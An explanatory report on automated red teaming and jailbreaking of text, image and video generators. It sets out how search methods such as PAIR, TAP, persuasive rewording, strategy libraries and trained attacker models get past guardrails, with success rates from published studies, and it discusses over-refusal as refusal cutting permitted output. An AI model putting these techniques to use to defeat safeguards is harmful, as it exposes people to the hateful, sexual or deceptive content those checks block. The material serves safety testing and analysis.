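# Automated jailbreaking of text, image and video generators, and the sexist, racist and election-manipulating output it elicits

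## What are guardrails, and what counts as jailbreaking them?

Generative AI systems, or generators, produce text, images or video in response to a request, often called a prompt. The companies that run them publish rules about what people may make and add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a generator from producing prohibited output. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a generator to produce such output despite its guardrails.

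People found the first jailbreaks by repeatedly rewording their requests by hand. Researchers now also write programs to do this, usually using a language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). Using a program to search for a system's failures is called automated red teaming, after the military practice of having a "red team" play the enemy. Developers test their own products this way before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the documentation for a video generator, lists automated red teaming alongside tests by human specialists. Academics and security firms test generators from outside, and some of the news stories about generators producing hateful or deceptive material start from their results.

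A rule that nobody feels strongly about makes it easier to see what such a result means. Suppose a greeting-card company offers a generator for verses, pictures and short clips, and prohibits material that ridicules cats.

### One request, from prompt to picture

A user of the card generator asks for a cat failing a spelling test, to show how stupid cats are. This is a direct request, meaning one for prohibited material with no attempt to get round the guardrails. A typical commercial system filters the request, rewrites it, passes it to a model trained to refuse prohibited requests, and filters the result. The order varies between products, and some lack a step.

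The simplest filter on requests is a word list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test prompts for image generators, distinguishes word lists from classifiers, which are models trained to sort risky requests from safe ones. A list that pairs "cat" with "stupid" catches our user's request, but it misses one that calls the animal slow on the uptake and blocks a card reading "whoever called cats stupid never met mine". A classifier handles synonyms better, but Zhang and colleagues note that it generalises poorly to kinds of material absent from its training data. Companies have therefore begun to give the written policy to a language model and have it assess each request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on an image generator, describes a check of this kind before the request reaches the image model, followed by a second model that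 examines the words together with any uploaded picture. The two need to be examined together because whether "add a dunce's cap" is harmless depends on who is in the photograph.

Many image generators then expand the request before drawing. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows a request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat becoming a paragraph that describes a tailored tuxedo, a crisp white shirt and a dramatic shadow. Several versions of Google's Imagen generator rewrite requests by default. Rewriting is meant to improve the picture, but it also affects safety because the image model works from the longer text. If the card company filters only what the user typed, its filter misses whatever the rewriter adds. For example, the rewriter could add a tabby cat to a request for "a pupil failing a spelling test". Users can't always check for such additions, because Google Cloud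 returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for developers, lists a field for the revised prompt.

Trained refusal is a model's tendency to decline prohibited requests, which developers instil by rewarding it for doing so. Because the model learns from examples, an unusual framing can fall outside what it learned. Refusal can also block legitimate requests along with harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of both effects in a system where the chat model came first and could decline to call the image generator. OpenAI took thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the guardrails and ran them through the system twice, once with the filters alone and once with refusal added. Adding refusal raised the share that produced nothing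 prohibited from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for fulfilling permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, refusal moved each score by only 0.3 points. Over-refusal therefore seems to affect mostly people whose legitimate requests are close to what is prohibited, a group that would include satirists and teachers.

Filtering the finished result has the big advantage that the user's wording no longer matters, but the filter must work out meaning from the output. A picture of a cat holding a failed test might be ridicule, or it might belong to a kind story about a cat who learns to spell. Video makes this harder. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters for the Sora 2 video generator that covered individual frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. A clip could pass each check and still break the card company's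 rule. For example, it might show a cat at a blackboard with laughter on the soundtrack, which leaves no words in a transcript.

How often an image generator blocks a prompt, rather than returning a harmless picture, depends on the subject. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures. For one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and a prohibited picture would have reached the user in 1.09% of cases. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts. In the hate category it blocked only 11.9%, while 87.7% produced a harmless picture, and the results for political prompts were similar. The lack of a refusal is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail has failed. A tester who counted every returned picture as a successful jailbreak would have reported a failure rate near 78%, whereas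 OpenAI's own count gives about 1%. OpenAI's count is limited because it relies on automated labels and a fixed list of prompts, which cannot adapt to the system as a determined person or a search program can.

Some guardrails work across many requests. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated detection, user reports and human review, with penalties that range from warnings to closing an account. Someone who sends the card generator a single request will hardly notice these measures, but they might affect a program that sends two thousand variations of a request about stupid cats.

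### Four events behind the same headline

Suppose a newspaper prints the card generator's picture of a cat in a dunce's cap and reports that the AI mocks cats. At least four different things could have happened.

The system may have been open to a jailbreak. In that case, the company had a guardrail against exactly this picture, but a user deliberately reworded the request until one version got through. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports a real case, in which the testing firm Mindgard altered a harmless viral prompt and got violent and sexual images from ChatGPT.

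Sometimes a user asks outright for risky content and the system complies, which takes no skill and means the guardrail was missing or very weak. Openly released image models often behave this way. Zhang and colleagues gave eight of them clearly worded, undisguised risky prompts, and between 77% and 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one risky image in two tries. These figures run high because the team had first tested the prompts on two of the same eight models and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content.

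A third possibility is bias. The user asked for "a pupil failing a spelling test" and got a cat in eighteen pictures out of twenty. A filter that checks one picture at a time would miss this, because each picture is unobjectionable and the pattern shows only across the set. OpenAI measured gender bias in its GPT-4o image generator using neutral requests for individuals, such as "a doctor". Men made up 79% of the people in the results, compared with 86% for its earlier generator, DALL·E 3. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini Omni Flash treats deliberate misuse and failures during innocent use as separate areas of safety work.

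Finally, the company may permit the picture. OpenAI's rules for the GPT-4o generator allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context. They also allowed pictures of adult public figures, which the company had tried to block altogether in the earlier DALL·E series. An inoffensive picture of a serving politician was therefore a guardrail failure in DALL·E but ordinary use in GPT-4o.

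The Malwarebytes article shows how easily jailbreaking a guardrail can be confused with the absence of one. It goes from Mindgard's jailbreak of ChatGPT to the sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made when reporters asked for them, and it ranks Grok as the worse offender. That ranking may well be fair, but specialists had to work around ChatGPT's guardrail, whereas Grok mostly did what it was asked. The repair for ChatGPT was therefore to strengthen an existing guardrail, and for Grok it was to add one. In January 2026, xAI introduced a technical block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Tests of Grok from before and after that change are tests of different systems, even if the requests are identical.

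### What providers' written rules prohibit

Whether a picture counts as a failure depends on whose rule applies. Three large providers publish general rules for their users: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026), which now governs Grok.

| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
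| Hate | Hate-based violence; threats, harassment, defamation | Hatred and hate speech; harassment, bullying, insults | No clause on hate speech; bars defamatory depictions of a person |
| Sexualised images | Sexual violence; non-consensual intimate content; any sexualisation of minors | Sexually explicit content generally, such as pornography; non-consensual intimate imagery; child sexual abuse material | Undressing real people or showing them in a sexual context; pornographic likenesses; sexualising children |
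| Elections | Election interference; discouraging participation; political campaigning as such | Misleading claims about democratic processes, made in order to deceive | No clause on elections; bars deceptive impersonation and forged endorsements |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Possible for education, documentary, science, art or a substantial public benefit | Official red teams, or written consent, for getting round safeguards |

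All three providers prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent, at least in substance. Their rules on hate differ. Google's ban on hate speech clearly covers a racist joke that threatens nobody, while OpenAI's general policy would cover it only through a broader term such as harassment. SpaceXSI has no specific clause for it, though its ban on "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" is broad enough to cover a lot. A missing clause does not show that a provider permits something, let alone that its generator will produce it.

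OpenAI's and Google's rules differ more sharply on elections. Suppose a campaigner wants five thousand personalised, truthful messages to voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits campaign messaging at that scale, honest or not, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. Google's election clause concerns deception, so it doesn't cover truthful messages. OpenAI does allow help with a speech that the campaigner will deliver in person. Its rule therefore depends on quantity and distribution, and a filter that examines one request at a time has little chance of telling a paragraph of the speech from one of the five thousand messages.

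Individual products also have stricter rules than a company's general policies. OpenAI's usage policies do not mention erotic images of consenting or fictional adults, but the company said it aimed to stop the GPT-4o image generator from producing any erotic imagery.

Whether an output counts as a jailbreak depends on the rule it is judged against, so a test that doesn't use the provider's own rules can count permitted output as a failure. Zhang and colleagues based their fourteen risk categories on the policies of seven providers, which gives broad coverage but matches no single provider's rules. In *RISE*, a method for testing commercial image generators, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) instead used female nudity for their main comparisons, because every system they tested consistently prohibited it and human reviewers agreed on it more often than on hate or violence. This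 makes the measurement cleaner, but the category they measured best does not bear directly on racism or elections.

All three providers, however, forbid jailbreaking itself. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who runs an uninvited test may be breaking the company's rules.

### The parts of an automated test

An automated test has three roles. The target is the generator being tested, together with any filters around it. The attacker model is a language model that writes the trial requests. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the rule. In the cat example, the attacker model writes a request, the card generator returns a picture, and the judge scores the picture for ridicule. The attacker model then uses the score to write its next request.

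Researchers outside the company usually have black-box access, which means that they see only what the target returns, as an ordinary user does. Google Cloud explains that Google's video generator Veo can return an error message with a code for the category of violation, such as hate, and that receiving fewer videos than requested means a filter has blocked some of them. But an outsider who does get a prohibited video generally cannot tell which layers let it through. The developer can test layers separately. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters by generating videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that does not refuse, and then checking how many of the prohibited videos the filters caught.

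A report also has to state the target's settings, because the same model at two moderation levels counts as two targets in a test. OpenAI, for example, lets developers who build on its image models choose between a default level of moderation and a less restrictive one.

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The success rate depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Suppose a program sends 100 requests to the card generator and receives three pictures for each. The judge finds ridicule in 15 of the 300 pictures, and those 15 come from 12 requests. The rate is 12% if an attempt is a request and 5% if it is a picture. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the results of an earlier method, the rate was 6.7% by prompt and 2.9% by image. Generating more pictures per request is enough to widen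 the gap. If each picture independently has a probability *p* of breaking the rule, the chance that at least one of *k* pictures breaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% chance per picture becomes about 14% over three.

Kharlapenko and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of its three images passes the judge's threshold, and on three commercial targets they report rates of up to 13% after human review. That does not contradict the 1.09% in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI ran a fixed list across all its categories on a newer product, whereas the RISE team let a program search for weak points and gave every prompt three chances. (Both figures also depend on how often the judge is right.)

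### From hand-written tests to language models that test language models

The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Before the term was applied to chatbots, developers had people try to provoke offensive replies from their systems. This was slow and expensive, and testers found only the problems they thought to test for.

In February 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which used a machine to write the tests. One language model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Modern tests use the same three roles. The team's simplest way of producing questions was to prompt the model for a list. Other methods gave it earlier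 successful questions as examples or as training data, and the most aggressive used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever a question drew an offensive answer. The experiment produced tens of thousands of offensive replies. The harder the team pushed for success, the more alike the questions became, a trade-off that later methods share. Many of the questions were ordinary, so a good share of these failures were bias or plain compliance rather than jailbreaks in the sense used here.

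Hand-written jailbreaks became popular only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users began trading role-play scripts. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Tests of image generators also shifted from human-written prompts to machine-written ones. Two of the early collections that Zhang and colleagues describe took their prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of prompts from real users, and one of these collections, I2P, gathered about 4,700. Another early project, SneakyPrompt, used the language model GPT-4 to write 200 risky prompts. By 2026, hand-written prompts had become much less effective. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that providers had often patched the ones that used to work, and that several older jailbreaking programs owed most of their success to the prompts people had given them at the start.

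## How does a program find jailbreaks in a text model?

Because providers patch well-known jailbreaks, most automated tests generate new requests as they run. The program writes a request, sends it to the target model and has a judge score the reply. It then revises the request and tries again until the judge scores a reply as a success or the program reaches its request limit.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the task as a search problem. For a target T and a judge J, the program looks for a prompt P such that

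J(P, R) = 1, where R is a reply that T generates to P,

and J gives 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The reply usually involves some chance, because a language model draws each word from a range of likely ones. The same prompt can therefore fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how far repetition alone can go. They sent each request 100 times without changing it, and for half of the requests a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful reply. Anyone who credits a search method with skill has to rule out this kind of luck first.

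Programs differ mainly in how much they use the target's replies. Suppose the greeting-card generator refuses to write a verse about how stupid cats are. A program with a fixed template puts every request into the same prewritten prompt, and a persuasive rewriter composes a new argument for each request, but neither uses the reply. A refining program uses the refusal to revise its prompt, and a tree search does this with several versions of the prompt at once.

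### Fixed templates and persuasive rewording

A fixed template changes every request in the same way, for example by setting it inside a story or encoding its letters. Templates are easy to test in bulk, but their success varies between models. When Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most successful templates from a public website, the average success rate was 56% on the openly released model Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

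Results from 2026 are just as uneven. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, ranks role-play and templates among the most effective attacks on the systems it covers. Across its categories of harm, 15% to 23% of replies to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. Results probably vary because some companies have closed these holes and others haven't, according to Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks from published jailbreaks and tested 1,000 random mixtures of them, plus 500 put together by an experienced tester. They counted a mixture as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, all related to weapons or hacking.

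In July 2026, 63 of the random mixtures were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. They found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Expertise also made a big difference on the weaker systems, where 385 of the tester's 500 mixtures were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Developers have worked hardest on guardrails against weapons and hacking requests, so a system that fails there probably fails elsewhere too. But passing a weapons test is only weak evidence that a system will refuse to write racist jokes.

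Persuasive rewording replaces the frame with an argument. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques, such as logical appeals and expert endorsement, from psychology, marketing and related fields. They then trained a language model to rewrite any plain request using a named technique. For the cat verse, the rewritten request might cite the approval of an imaginary veterinary society. Each rewording is new and reads like ordinary prose, so a filter can't catch it by matching a fixed phrase. With up to ten tries per request, the method succeeded more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Those models and success rates are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

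### Refining one request

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), designed by Chao and colleagues, the attacker model uses its failed prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score to write the next prompt. If the card generator refuses because the verse would demean cats, the next prompt might ask for gentle teasing that a cat would enjoy. The attacker model keeps the whole exchange in its context, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier attempts.

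A tester can divide a fixed number of requests into a few long conversations or many short ones. PAIR, a method built around revising prompts, makes N separate attempts of at most K rounds each, so it sends at most N × K requests. Its designers generally found it effective to make N much larger than K. Their main experiments used 30 attempts of three rounds, or at most 90 requests, so most of the variety came from new attempts rather than from revision.

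Ninety requests was very few at the time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the leading automated method of that year, which used roughly 256,000 evaluations of the target per goal. It worked on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. The program added a string of characters to the request, then replaced parts of the string to make an agreeable opening more likely. It chose the replacements using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. The result usually looked like gibberish. Zou and colleagues then tried these strings on commercial models, where they worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

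This approach is now mostly obsolete, at least for attacks on commercial chatbots. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in tests, strings from the same method succeeded at most 15% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The strings are also gibberish, which a filter can easily spot. PAIR produces readable prompts and needs only black-box access.

### Searching a tree of requests

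PAIR follows one line of revision at a time within each attempt. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended it into a method called TAP, for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which explores several lines together. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator, which is another language model, discards variations that no longer ask for the original thing.
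3. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If one is a jailbreak, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and drops the others.

The second step matters because an attacker model tends to stray from its goal after a few refusals. It may write a prompt for a verse about a sleepy cat, which wastes a request because the card generator will comply without producing anything harmful.

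Three numbers limit the size of the search. The branching factor is how many variations the attacker model writes for each prompt, the width is how many prompts survive a round, and the depth is the number of rounds. Take a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. The search starts from one root, the original request, and the first round produces 3 variations. All 3 fit within the width, so the second round produces 9. Only the best 4 of those survive, and the third round produces 12. The search therefore tries at most

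3 + 9 + 12 = 24 requests.

Without the limit on width, the third round would have 27 variations and the total would be 39, with every further round three times as large as the one before. A real search often sends the target far fewer than 24 requests, either because it succeeds early or because the evaluator throws out variations before the program sends them. The search also needs computation beyond these requests, because the attacker model has to write each variation and the evaluator has to read it.

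Mehrotra and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn to test what it adds. On GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 harmful requests and sent the target an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the team repeated the search many times to make up for the smaller tree. Without the check for drift, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4, because off-topic prompts filled places within the width limit that useful ones could have taken.

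TAP's tree search doesn't always beat PAIR on newer models. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave both methods at most ten requests per goal on AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful instructions. TAP did better on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 73.5% to 27.7%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 66.5% to 40.6%, but PAIR did better on GPT-5.4, by 29.4% to 19.6%. A second collection of requests gave the same pattern. Rankings also depend on the budget. Two other methods swapped places when Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

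The best evidence that reading the model's replies helps an attacker comes from *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It compared an attacker that revised its prompt after each reply with one that made the same number of requests as independent tries. Revision did better, and its lead grew with the number of requests. The attacker's goal was to make a model break an instruction from its developer, which resembles getting prohibited content out of it but isn't the same task.

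### Four kinds of attack on three Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested all these families on a large scale. An automated toolkit tried to get three recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, to carry out 7,826 harmful intents. These are short statements of things a model should refuse to do, ranging from fraud and malware to hate speech and self-harm. The attacker models were open models without safety training, so they never refused to write a prompt. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

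| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates (six kinds) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (part of the list only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The rows don't all count attempts the same way. For tree search, one attempt is a whole search on one intent, which may contain up to 24 requests because Franco used the settings of the worked example above. For persuasion, an attempt is a single rewording. For templates, each of the six counts separately, which gives 46,956 attempts per model. This makes the templates look slightly worse than they were, but even if their 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 had all fallen on different intents, the six together would have succeeded on only about 1% of the list.

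The gap between tree search and persuasion is harder to interpret. Tree search had as many as 24 tries where persuasion had one, so its higher success rate could come from the extra tries as much as from reading the replies. Franco attributes most of the successes to adaptive attacks, meaning those that respond to refusals. But roughly half of the tree-search successes against the two Fable models came in the first of the three rounds. (The share is approximate because the study's counts by round don't quite match its confirmed totals.) In TAP as its designers describe it, the attacker model writes the first round before it has seen any reply from the target, so these first-round successes don't seem to have depended on adaptation.

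Each later round added less than the one before, partly because a search stops once it succeeds, so only the harder intents reach round three. Still, a deeper search would probably have gained little. Watching for accounts that send many variations of one request is also of limited use to a provider, since a user with a single aim may succeed within three.

#### The newer model did worse

Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, Fable 5. Across tree search and persuasion, the two attacks run on all three models with the same intents, the confirmed success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion, where confirmed successes rose from 33 to 597. A single well-argued request worked on Fable 5.1 almost as often as a full tree search.

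Fable 5.1 wasn't worse than Fable 5 in every category. Under tree search, its jailbreak rate on child-safety intents was 5.5%, against 10.2% for Fable 5. The models also had different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 failed most often on technical requests, including 26.7% of those about phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 resisted technical requests but failed on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. A company that chose a model by its overall rate could easily end up with the one that is weakest on the kinds of requests its customers make.

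Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later, using a newer attacker model from the same family, so a better attacker could account for some of the difference. Franco gives three reasons to think it doesn't account for all of the difference. A stronger attacker should raise the success rate of every kind of attack by a similar amount, but persuasion's success rate rose far more than tree search's. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make any category safer, yet child safety improved. Finally, the two attacker models are similar in size and lineage.

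The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because a better attacker model might well help persuasion more than it helps tree search. Persuasion gets only one request, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes, whereas a tree search can recover from a poor first draft. A better attacker probably does not explain all of the eighteenfold rise, but the size of the regression is uncertain. The study did not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, a test that would settle the question.

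#### Fable 5 answered less often

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from silence. Across tree search and persuasion it returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so the success rate is a product of two things:

success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts

Tree search succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, mainly because Fable 5 answered only about 52% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered about 84%. Among answered attempts, the success rates were nearly the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was modestly worse at 12.1%. Persuasion succeeded in 0.7% of answered attempts against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 was better at resisting persuasive arguments even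 when it answered.

An empty reply to a request for a ransom note means the guardrail worked, but to someone choosing a model for customers with legitimate questions, it could be a warning of over-refusal. The test included only harmful requests, so it can't show how often Fable 5 stays silent on harmless ones. The comparison among answered attempts is also flawed, because which attempts were answered depends on the model. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most blatant requests and answered the subtle ones, its 9.7% comes from a different mix of requests than Opus 4.8's 10.1%.

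The study also left out the filters, system prompts and monitoring that a company might add to a product built on one of these models. Franco expects such measures to lower the rates further, so the table describes the models more than the products built on them. The study's conclusion that the models remain "reliably breakable" seems too strong for any one intent, since more than nine searches in ten failed. It better describes the whole campaign, in which a cheap program, without an expert running it, collected 620 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5 and more than 1,280 from each of the others.

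### Searching for strategies instead of requests

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every goal, so finding a prompt that elicits a rude verse about cats doesn't help them find one that elicits a rude verse about dogs. Several systems from 2026 therefore search over strategies, which are general procedures for turning any request into a jailbreak attempt, and keep the ones that work.

Wen and colleagues' system starts with 16 strategies from earlier research. For each new goal, it picks the strategy with the best record on that type of harm, after adding a bonus for rarely tried strategies so that it doesn't settle on one too soon. It updates the record after each reply. With ten requests per goal, the system had an average success rate of 72.0% on AdvBench across eight models, compared with 63.9% when it chose strategies in random order. Having a variety of strategies mattered at least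 as much as their order. The best single strategy for each model succeeded on an average of 54.0% of goals, while all 16 together covered 72.6%.

When the library fails, a language model looks for a pattern in the failures and writes new strategies. This second stage raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 13.9% to 62.5%. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the system had up to 20 additional requests per goal and was scored on the same goals it had used to develop the strategies. But the additional requests can't explain the whole increase, since TAP reached only 28.5% on that model with a budget of 30 requests.

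*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, uses an AI coding agent to rewrite the attack program itself. The agent reads the latest results, proposes reasons why some attempts failed, edits the program and keeps the edit if the score improves. The team tested three levels of freedom on GPT-4.1. An agent that could change only numerical settings averaged 46% success late in the search. One that could also add new templates averaged 64%, and one that could change anything in the program averaged 79%. Success made up 60% of the agent's score, and variety and coverage made up the rest. This was a sensible precaution against the repetitive questions that Perez and colleagues got when they pushed hardest for success. Producing two sets of 200 test prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

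*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to revise 47 published attack methods, combine them and invent others. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The team then let agents choose freely from the resulting collection, with ten requests for each of 50 goals. The agents succeeded on every goal against GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and on 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

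These rates are about ten times as high as those in the Italian study. They also seem to contradict Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tests were different. Timm and colleagues asked whether one fixed mixture would work on most requests about weapons or hacking, while Ma and colleagues needed only one success per goal and could switch strategy after each failure. Better strategies may explain much of the gap with the Italian study. But that study and Ma and colleagues' share no target model and use different lists of goals, and Ma and colleagues relied on a single judge model, while Franco required four out of five to agree. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes until someone runs the newer method on the Italian study's models and intents.

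Developers also use these searches for defence. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, alongside a changing group of defender models. They rewarded the attacker when an attack worked, and the defenders when they resisted it and finished their task. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. The training focused on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model that reads it. Ma and colleagues' perfect score on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that resistance to planted instructions carries over only partly to requests for prohibited content.

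## How does the search change for images and video?

The search loop used on text models also works on image generators, but each attempt yields less information. When a chatbot refuses to write a verse about stupid cats, its reply usually includes a reason, which PAIR passes to the attacker model. An image generator often returns only an error, which may not show whether one filter blocked the request because of a word in it or the generator drew the cat and another filter blocked the picture.

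Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, sort what an outsider can see into three outcomes: a refusal, a harmless picture and a prohibited picture. They do not rank refusals above or below harmless pictures. A refusal gives the attacker no picture, but it suggests that the request still contained the prohibited idea for a filter to catch. If the card generator returns a picture of a cat with a book, the request has probably lost its insult.

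Each try also takes more resources. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) sent a text model 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. Kharlapenko and colleagues limited the main search of RISE, their method for image generators, to 2,500 pictures per product. The search's speed depended mainly on how fast the provider returned pictures and how many it allowed. RISE asks for three pictures per request, so this limit covers only about 830 requests.

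The search repeats each request because image generators, like text models, give different results from one try to the next. If a request works a third of the time, a program that checks only one picture will wrongly discard the request two times in three. Checking three pictures reduces that error rate to (2/3)³, or about 30%.

A person or program then has to examine the picture. A simple classifier can detect bare skin, but recognising ridicule or hatred requires understanding what the picture means. Cao and colleagues, for example, measured discrimination with an algorithm that classifies skin colour, which can help show who is in a picture but not whether the picture demeans them. Even violence depends on context, since a red liquid may look like blood until the viewer notices the objects around it. Newer searches therefore judge pictures with a vision-language model, which can answer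 written questions about a picture.

### Altering the words

Early attacks on image generators changed individual words. SneakyPrompt, from 2023, altered tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, to get past the filters of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, according to *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). This could work because the filter and the image model were separate programs that interpreted the same text differently. SneakyPrompt searched for wording that the filter scored as harmless but that still led the image model to draw the original idea.

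Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, a safety test for video generators, write the goal of a related method as a constrained search. Given a plain request P, the program looks for an altered request P′ that

maximises harm(T(P′)), subject to similarity(P, P′) > δ and filter(P′) < ε

where T(P′) is what the target produces. The first condition keeps the altered request close to the original in meaning, so that the search doesn't wander off to sleepy cats. The second keeps it below the score at which the filter blocks a request.

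Changing words works much less well against a system that assesses a request's meaning and then checks the finished picture. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, human reviewers confirmed no violations.

### Training a model to write requests

A second family of methods trains the attacker model itself. In RPG-RT, the method of Cao and colleagues, a language model writes several variations of each starting prompt and sends them to the target. The program then compares the variations in pairs. One that produced a prohibited picture always beats one that didn't. Between two variations that both produced prohibited pictures, or both produced harmless ones, the higher score wins:

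score = harm in the picture + c × similarity to the intended picture

The number c sets the weight given to similarity. The program gets the intended picture by giving the original prompt to an image model without guardrails. Cao and colleagues also had to train a separate scoring model, because the usual measure of similarity between two pictures mixes harmful content with everything else. For example, two pictures of a classroom can score as very similar even if only one shows the cat being humiliated.

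The attacker model trains on these comparisons, learns which kind of variation tends to win, and starts another round. After training, it can rewrite prompts that were not in its training data. Cao and colleagues tested the method on nineteen image systems with different guardrails, on commercial services including DALL·E 3 and Leonardo.ai, and on video models. On the commercial services, it succeeded at least twice as often as the methods they compared it with, as measured by their own automated detectors.

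FGPI, another method from 2025, trains its attacker model on a collection of requests that seem to have worked. On well-guarded products, few requests succeed, so the attacker has little to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues showed this with an open image model and a filter whose strictness they could adjust. With a lenient filter, their version of FGPI produced violations in 8.3% of pictures, according to an automated judge. When they tightened only the filter, the rate fell to zero. Training against the strict filter from the start also gave zero. They had to rebuild FGPI from its published description, so the original might do somewhat better, but a second training method failed in the same way.

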